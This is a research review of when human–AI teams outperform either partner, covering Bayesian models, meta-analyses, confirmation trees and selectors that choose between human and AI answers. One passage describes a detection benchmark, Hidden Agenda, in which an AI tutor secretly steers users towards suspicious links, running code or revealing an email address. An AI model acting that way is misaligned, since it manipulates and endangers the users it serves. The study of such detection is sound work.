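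People changed their probability estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident judgement, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Bayes' rule predicts the largest changes for people who are unsure. Evidence that favours an outcome by 4 to 1 should raise its probability from 50% to 80%, but from 5% to only 17%.

In aggregate, two other rules predicted the answers better than the equation used for the radiologists, including on data that Kovach and colleagues had not used for fitting. Under both rules, people move part of the way towards a belief that agrees with the recommendation. The tasks differ in an important way, since CheXpert gave probabilities and this AI gave only one of two verdicts. Still, the thresholds for correlation neglect assume that people combine evidence by Bayes' rule, apart from one or two errors, and these participants did not.

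### Advisers that know when they are wrong

People can make good use of an AI if its confidence is informative and they have a chance to learn what it means. In the experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy*, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and had to say which of four colours was the most common. One colour had 150 dots and the others had 100 each. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials.

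Each participant worked with one of five AI advisers. Four were the 66% accurate advisers mentioned earlier, and the fifth was only 55% accurate but had almost perfectly informative confidence. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for ideal switching between the AI and a person who is equally likely to be right on every case.

| AI's accuracy | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | Person before advice | Person after advice | Accuracy from the formula |
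|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The four equally accurate advisers produced gains of 10 to 25 points. People did about as well with the first as if they had always copied the AI, and with the fourth they did 12 points better than the AI alone.

The adviser with 55% accuracy was slightly less accurate than the group it advised, but it raised that group's accuracy by 21 points, more than three of the four more accurate advisers did. L2CU's entry condition would probably have kept the average member of this group from working with the most helpful kind of adviser.

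People came within about four points of the formula's result in every group, so they used advice much better than the radiologists did. The formula's result is not quite the best possible, because people's own confidence also contained some information. The feedback after each trial may explain part of the difference from the radiologists. The dot task was also simpler, and the researchers set the advisers' accuracy and confidence directly. They did not vary how much evidence the partners shared, so the experiment shows that informative confidence is valuable but does not test how shared evidence affects that value.

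### Measuring the overlap

The main untested part of the theory is λ. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* leaves its measurement to later work, and Kong and colleagues provide first estimates from ChatBench, a data set in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers had help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers who had first answered alone.

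With the AI, their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. To estimate overlap, the researchers measured how closely the workers' confidence and the AI's success rate varied together from question to question:

| AI | Estimated overlap λ | AI alone | Workers with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.13 | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. These figures fit the idea that overlap depends on the subject, but the difference between the two AIs shows that it also depends on the system.

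All these values are far below the level at which correlation neglect would do harm. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about 0.29 of the ideal weight, and at that weight an AI can harm people only if the overlap exceeds 0.86. Their main mistake was trusting GPT-4o too little. They followed it in 70% of disagreements. A rule computed from their confidence and GPT-4o's success rate followed it in 92% and would have raised their accuracy by 2.6 points.

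With Llama, the same kind of rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. The workers could read Llama's answers and judge the reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. A person can therefore make a better final decision than a rule if the person sees information that the rule does not use.

The data rule out complete correlation neglect, but the overlap was too small to tell how much of it the workers noticed. The estimates of λ are also rough because they use the AI's success rate over up to 50 attempts to represent the strength of its evidence on a question. Random error in that success rate would make the overlap look smaller than it is.

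A direct test would keep the AI's accuracy fixed, vary how much of its evidence people already have, and check whether its help becomes harmful at the predicted point. Neither the radiology experiment nor the ChatBench analysis did this. Kong and colleagues note that the radiology data contain everything needed to estimate λ. The overlap could be much higher in radiology than in ChatBench because both partners read the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues did not estimate it, so it is unclear on which side of the thresholds chest radiology falls.

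## Do the teams tested so far gain where the theory says they should?

In the Bayesian models, a team's gain depends on the gap between the partners' accuracy, how strongly their errors correlate, and how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Few experiments measured all three, so most can test only part of the theory. Its predictions hold up fairly well where researchers computed the joint answer from informative confidence. But teams in two large 2026 tests gained almost nothing, and the accuracy gap explains only one of those failures.

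### Advice in 106 experiments

The largest body of evidence concerns people who take advice from an AI. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

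Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. For example, a g of +0.5 against people alone means the team's average score was half a standard deviation higher.

| Stronger partner | Team against the person | Team against the better member |
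|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person | Same as the next column | +0.46 |

On average, people did better with the AI than alone, but the team did worse than its better member alone. The last row has only one number because the person there is stronger than the AI and so is the better member, which makes the two comparisons the same.

Pitawela and colleagues expect no improvement when the person is more accurate than the model, yet people in this position gained almost half a standard deviation (95% interval 0.28 to 0.66). The gain over the person alone tended to be larger when the AI was stronger, but the AI did not have to be better than the person to help.

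The evidence is indirect because people made the final decision in nearly all of these systems. It also comes from comparing different experiments. Experiments with strong AIs may have used different tasks, participants and kinds of advice from those with weak AIs, and the results varied far more than chance would explain.

### How a team can beat the person and lose to the AI

A team's gain over the person equals its gain over the AI plus the AI's lead over the person. If the AI is much better than the person, the team can do worse than the AI and still do much better than the person. So the negative average in the table does not mean that people would have done better without help.

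Teams beat their better member when the person was stronger but not when the AI was, and the reason for this is less obvious. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the same pattern can arise without any difference in judgement.

In a hypothetical task with two possible answers, one partner is right 85% of the time, the other 70%, and their errors are independent. The person makes the final decision. When the two disagree, she switches to the AI's answer in half the cases where it is right and a tenth of those where it is wrong.

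| | Person alone | AI alone | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stronger | 70% | 85% | 12.8% | 1.1% | 81.7% |
| Person stronger | 85% | 70% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 87.7% |

She is equally good at recognising useful advice in both rows. She gains almost 12 points with the stronger AI but still finishes 3 points below it. With the weaker AI she gains less than 3 points, which is enough to beat both her own score alone and the AI's. The results differ because she keeps her own answer in most disagreements, so she loses few points when she is usually right but many when the AI is usually right. To beat the stronger AI, she would have to accept its correct advice about 63% of the time instead of 50%.

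Such a habit would be consistent with the earlier experiments in which radiologists and online workers gave an AI's evidence only a quarter to a third of the weight they should have. The meta-analysis cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it lacks data on which disagreements people resolved correctly.

It also cannot test the theory's other predictions. It did not measure how the partners' errors correlated. It recorded whether people saw the AI's confidence and found that this made no significant difference, but the theory concerns how informative that confidence is.

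### Who is stronger is usually an accident

Vaccaro and colleagues say that little work had examined the partners' relative performance. Experimenters usually take one AI and one group of participants, so the choice of task determines which is stronger. Cabrera and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy the same and varied people's, but only by switching from hotel reviews to bird photographs, so another difference between the tasks could explain the result.

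A cleaner experiment would keep the people and the task the same and test AIs both less and more accurate than the people. The ImageNet-16H test came close to this for computed combinations. For advice, the dot experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* includes one such comparison, in which people reached the same accuracy with two advisers whose confidence was almost perfectly informative, although one adviser was 11 points less accurate than the other.

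### The same question for generative AI

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. The data released in October 2026 contain 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations.

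Only 171 of these comparisons included a score for the AI alone. In those, the team scored 0.35 standard deviations below its better member (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52), a somewhat larger shortfall than in 2024. The rest, more than nine tenths of the new evidence, don't show which partner was stronger, so they provide no information about the accuracy gap.

In the subset with both scores, teams beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. This is less encouraging for weaker AIs than the earlier data, but it does not establish that the AI must be stronger for a team to improve on the person. Vaccaro and colleagues call these subgroup analyses exploratory, and the kind of task varied along with the gap between AI and human performance. The AI's lead was mostly in tasks where people chose among set options, while people and AI performed similarly at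 creating content.

The data also combine accuracy with outcomes such as speed and creative quality, which a Bayesian model of two fallible answers doesn't predict. The automated pipeline may have introduced errors too. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Most participants in these experiments could not learn from cases with known answers, as a computed combination does. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what opportunities participants had to learn. In the typical study, people had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Participants received such feedback in only 10 of the papers.

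The researchers, who first released this re-analysis in December 2025, compared teams with their better member:

| Conditions | Comparisons | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

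Without explanations from the AI, it was uncertain whether feedback made a difference. The evidence was much clearer when the AI explained its answers. In that case, the data were 21 times as probable assuming feedback mattered as assuming it did not. A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which kinds of explanation accompany wrong answers, whereas without it a fluent explanation may simply persuade them.

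However, the most favourable estimate is based on 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. No study in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. The published version, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, has a milder title and calls for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

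Berger and colleagues also note that most studies report one average over all trials. If people improve with practice, that average understates how well they perform by the end. In the three studies with trial-by-trial data, people learned to side with a better AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. This fits the theory's emphasis on informative confidence, but the evidence comes from only three studies.

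### Experts who help stronger language models

The neuroscience study by Yáñez and colleagues is a more direct test, because a formula combined the answers and the researchers checked the conditions for a gain beforehand. Experts and language models had to tell real abstracts from 100 altered ones, which reported different results, such as a decrease instead of an increase. Each expert judged about three cases and rated their confidence on a slider.

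The models, three sizes of Llama 2, each chose the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the text that was more predictable to the model. The difference in perplexity between the two versions served as the model's confidence. Both people and models were more accurate when they were more confident. Cases that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, but matched less well with the cases that were hard for people.

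The theory predicts that a weaker partner can help under these conditions. The three models can form seven teams, counting each model alone as a team, and adding the experts improved all seven. This benefit became unreliable without confidence, which is some of the best evidence that confidence matters.

All seven improvements involve the same three models and the same 503 expert judgements, so they are not independent confirmations. The formula also gave every expert the same weight, so it shows what a typical expert adds rather than what the best or worst would.

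The study cannot show how large the accuracy gap can get before a team stops gaining, because Yáñez and colleagues deliberately kept the gap small. They expected people to add little to a vastly superior model, so they left out higher-scoring models and used cases written by GPT-4, on which the models' lead was smaller than on expert-written cases. The study also doesn't test the disputed condition, because the models outperformed the people throughout.

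### Diagnoses from mixed groups

A larger study of medical diagnosis, by Zöller and colleagues, covered more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and machines, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only AI systems. Adding an AI to a group of people improved the diagnoses, and so did adding people to a group of AIs.

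The researchers attribute the benefit of combining physicians with language models to systematic differences between human and machine errors, which supports the prediction about correlation. The benefit cannot come only from having one more opinion, since one of the best language models helped physicians more than another physician did. The best results came from groups with several people and several models, so we cannot infer from them what a single physician would gain from a single, less accurate model.

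### A map for two people and a machine

The effects of accuracy and correlation are easier to separate in the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person settles disagreements between a person and a machine. Berger and colleagues mapped the conditions under which the tree beats a three-person vote, the machine alone, or both.

Suppose first that everyone's errors are independent, with p_H for each person's accuracy and p_M for the machine's. Subtracting p_H from the formula for the tree's accuracy gives its gain over one person:

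p_H · (1 − p_H) · (2·p_M − 1)

The gain is positive whenever the machine is right more than half the time. Adding a machine with 60% accuracy to two people with 80% accuracy each would raise the team's accuracy to 83.2%. The gain requires the second person, so this result doesn't apply to one person working with one machine.

Beating the three-person vote takes a machine that is more accurate than a person. The tree also beats the machine if

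p_M < p_H² / (p_H² + (1 − p_H)²)

Together, these limits give the region in which the tree is the most accurate option:

| Accuracy of each person | Machine must be above | Machine must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% |

To make the answers correlated, the researchers treated the first person as a leader whose answer the others sometimes copy. They measured this dependence with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two decision-makers agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. The region shrinks as the person and the machine agree more, because a machine that repeats the person's errors can't be used to detect them.

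They then tested the map on six sets of existing data, without collecting new answers:

| Data | Cases | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, dermoscope images | 100 | 157 | Image network |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 | Image network |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | Image network |
| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | Regression on age and prior offences |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | Time-series model |
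| ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

In all six data sets, the tree beat the three-person vote but not the machine, as the map predicted. It also beat 15-person votes in every data set, though it used at most two people per case. Its lead over the three-person vote was stable when the researchers chose the machine's settings on one part of the data and tested them on another.

In the rearrest data, the machine was only slightly more accurate than one person, so the tree should have beaten the machine too if their errors had been independent. But people agreed with the machine slightly more than with each other, and their errors overlapped too much for the tree to improve on the machine.

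The tree is a poor test of the prediction about confidence, because it ignores how sure the machine is of each answer.

### Forecasts that nobody pooled at full strength

Forecasters routinely give probabilities, which a combination could use. On the two forecasting data sets, the tree beat the three-person vote by 10.4 points in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and 4.5 points on ForecastBench.

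The participants were members of the public recruited through services such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Berger and colleagues also rounded every forecast to yes or no, so a forecast of 51% counted the same as one of 95%.

The theory predicts a clearer gain if a model and forecasters of about equal skill have their full probabilities combined and do not all rely on the same evidence. Neither data set was used in that way.

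### Two attempts to pick the right partner

Two tests in 2026, both with recent language models, measured whether a system could choose, for each item, between the model's answer and that of a small group of people. This is selection, as in learning to defer, except that these systems could also use the people's confidence.

For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions on expert knowledge, facts, long texts, reasoning and deception by AI systems. They dropped 300 of the factual questions from the main test because GPT-5-mini answered over 98% of them correctly. They used 40% of the rest to calibrate confidence and set the rules, leaving 952 for the final comparison. The human answer was a majority vote among online workers.

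*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) used 3,957 items, many about unsafe actions, deception or bias. Three online raters voted on each item. The researchers compared the raters with two AI models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

The published rates imply these joint outcomes, with Sonnet as the AI in the second column:

| Who was right | Diverse tasks | Safety judgements |
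|---|---|---|
| Both | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Only the people | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Only the AI | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Neither | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| People in total | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI in total | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Perfect selector | 77.8% | 78.0% |

A perfect selector takes the right answer whenever either partner has it. If Ω is the share of items that only the people get right and R is the share that only the AI gets right, the perfect selector's accuracy exceeds the better partner's by the smaller of Ω and R. Ω was the smaller in both studies, so the most a selector could gain was 8.9 percentage points in one and 12.7 in the other.

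The real selectors captured very little of this. On the diverse tasks, the best rule reached 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone. The gain came from four more correct answers out of 952, three on factual questions that allowed a web search and one on graduate-level science. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect.

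In the safety study, the researchers tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing. They scored each one generously, using the rule that performed best on the test items. The average result was still 0.3 points worse than using the better partner alone.

### What confidence could have achieved

Xu and colleagues attribute their small gain partly to the low share of items, 8.9%, on which only the human was right. But a system that found all those items would have gained almost nine percentage points over the AI alone. The harder problem is to find them without overriding the AI on the 27.9% of items where only the AI was right.

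A short calculation shows how hard this is. Suppose the selector uses the people's answer whenever the AI's confidence falls below some threshold. As in Li and Steyvers' formula, let the confidence follow one bell curve when the AI is right and another, s standard deviations lower, when it is wrong. With the threshold at t, measured from the centre of the curve for right answers, the gain over the AI is

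Ω · Φ(t + s) − R · Φ(t)

The first term counts the AI's errors that people correct, and the second counts the right answers that the selector throws away. The best threshold is t = −ln(R/Ω)/s − s/2. The results for the two studies are:

| Chance that a right AI answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | Possible gain, diverse tasks | Possible gain, safety judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0 points | 0.9 points |
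| 70% | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 80% | 1.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 3.7 points | 7.6 points |

A wide accuracy gap makes selection much harder, even though a perfect selector would do equally well in both studies. On the diverse tasks, people are right only half the time, so the selector should choose their answer only when there is strong evidence that the AI is wrong. The observed gain of 0.4 points is about what confidence estimates of ordinary quality would produce. The result therefore fits the theory, but it provides little evidence about teams whose members are closer in accuracy.

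The safety study is harder to explain. The first column gives a 73% chance for Sonnet's stated confidence, and that should have allowed a gain of about 3.4 points.

The calculation assumes that, once we know whether the AI is right, its confidence gives no further information about whether the people are right. If people also struggle with the items the AI is unsure about, handing those items to them helps less. The partners also look nearly equal partly because the results are averaged across data sets. People had more to contribute on deception, and the AI had the advantage on bias and fairness. The gap within a single data set could be wide, and the researchers compared each selector with whichever partner was better on that data set. Finally, the AI's confidence can look informative overall because it differs between easy and hard data sets, even if it doesn't help identify errors within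 either kind.

### Similar accuracy, different errors and no gain

Hidden Agenda, one part of the diverse tasks, isolates the role of confidence unusually well. People and GPT-5-mini read conversations between a user and an AI tutor and judged whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. In some conversations, the tutor was secretly trying to make the user click a suspicious link, run code or reveal an email address. On the 60 test conversations, people were right 83.3% of the time and GPT-5-mini 81.7%.

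The people's and the AI's errors hardly overlapped. People noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, such as a conversation that gradually steered towards a researcher's email address. The AI noticed technical threats that people missed, such as dangerous links presented as teaching material. Since their accuracy was also similar, they look like an ideal case for a team.

The selector scored 81.7%, the same as the AI alone. Across the three deception data sets, the AI's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Calibration could not fix this, because rescaling the confidence scores adds no information about which answers are right. The theory predicts this failure for a selector that relies on the AI's confidence, though 60 conversations were too few to detect a small gain.

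Confidence could not reliably show whether a person or the AI should handle an item, but other information might. Xu and colleagues suggest sending technical threats to the AI and social manipulation to people. The later safety study used a related approach, in which a language model read each item and judged whether the person or the AI was likely to do better. This caught more of the AI's errors than a rule based on the AI's consistency, but it also overruled more of the AI's correct answers.

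In *Human-AI Complementarity*, an earlier fact-checking study, people were 80.6% accurate, the AI 87.7% and the hybrid 89.3%, according to figures that Xu and colleagues used to plan their own experiment. The hybrid's gain of 1.6 points over the AI is larger than the gain in either later study, although the gap between human and AI accuracy was moderate and wider than in the safety study. The accuracy gap alone evidently does not determine how much a selector gains.

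### Advice can make errors more alike

The safety study also measured how errors correlate, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation was about 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On the held-out items, a perfect selector would have reached 78% to 79% with people and one model, but only 74.9% with the two models. This matches the pattern in ImageNet-16H, where people and networks erred more independently than two networks did, even though the safety study used much newer systems and quite different tasks.

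That advantage shrank when the raters saw the AI's suggestions before they answered. In one version, they saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In another, the AI broke the question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater.

| | Right when the AI was wrong, unassisted | Right when the AI was wrong, assisted | Overall accuracy, assisted |
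|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy changed by at most two percentage points from the unassisted 62.5%. But with assistance, the raters repeated many of the AI's errors and gained mostly on items that the AI had right. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the share of items on which only the raters were right fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so a perfect selector would have had little more than half as much to gain.

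Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on 122 questions GPT-5-mini was unsure about. Showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second estimate is uncertain. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

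This assistance improved people's own accuracy, but it also removed some of the independent evidence that makes it worthwhile to later combine their answers with the AI's. Researchers in the safety study recruited raters separately for each form of assistance instead of assigning them at random, so some of the difference could reflect who took part. However, the difference appeared with both models and both forms of help.
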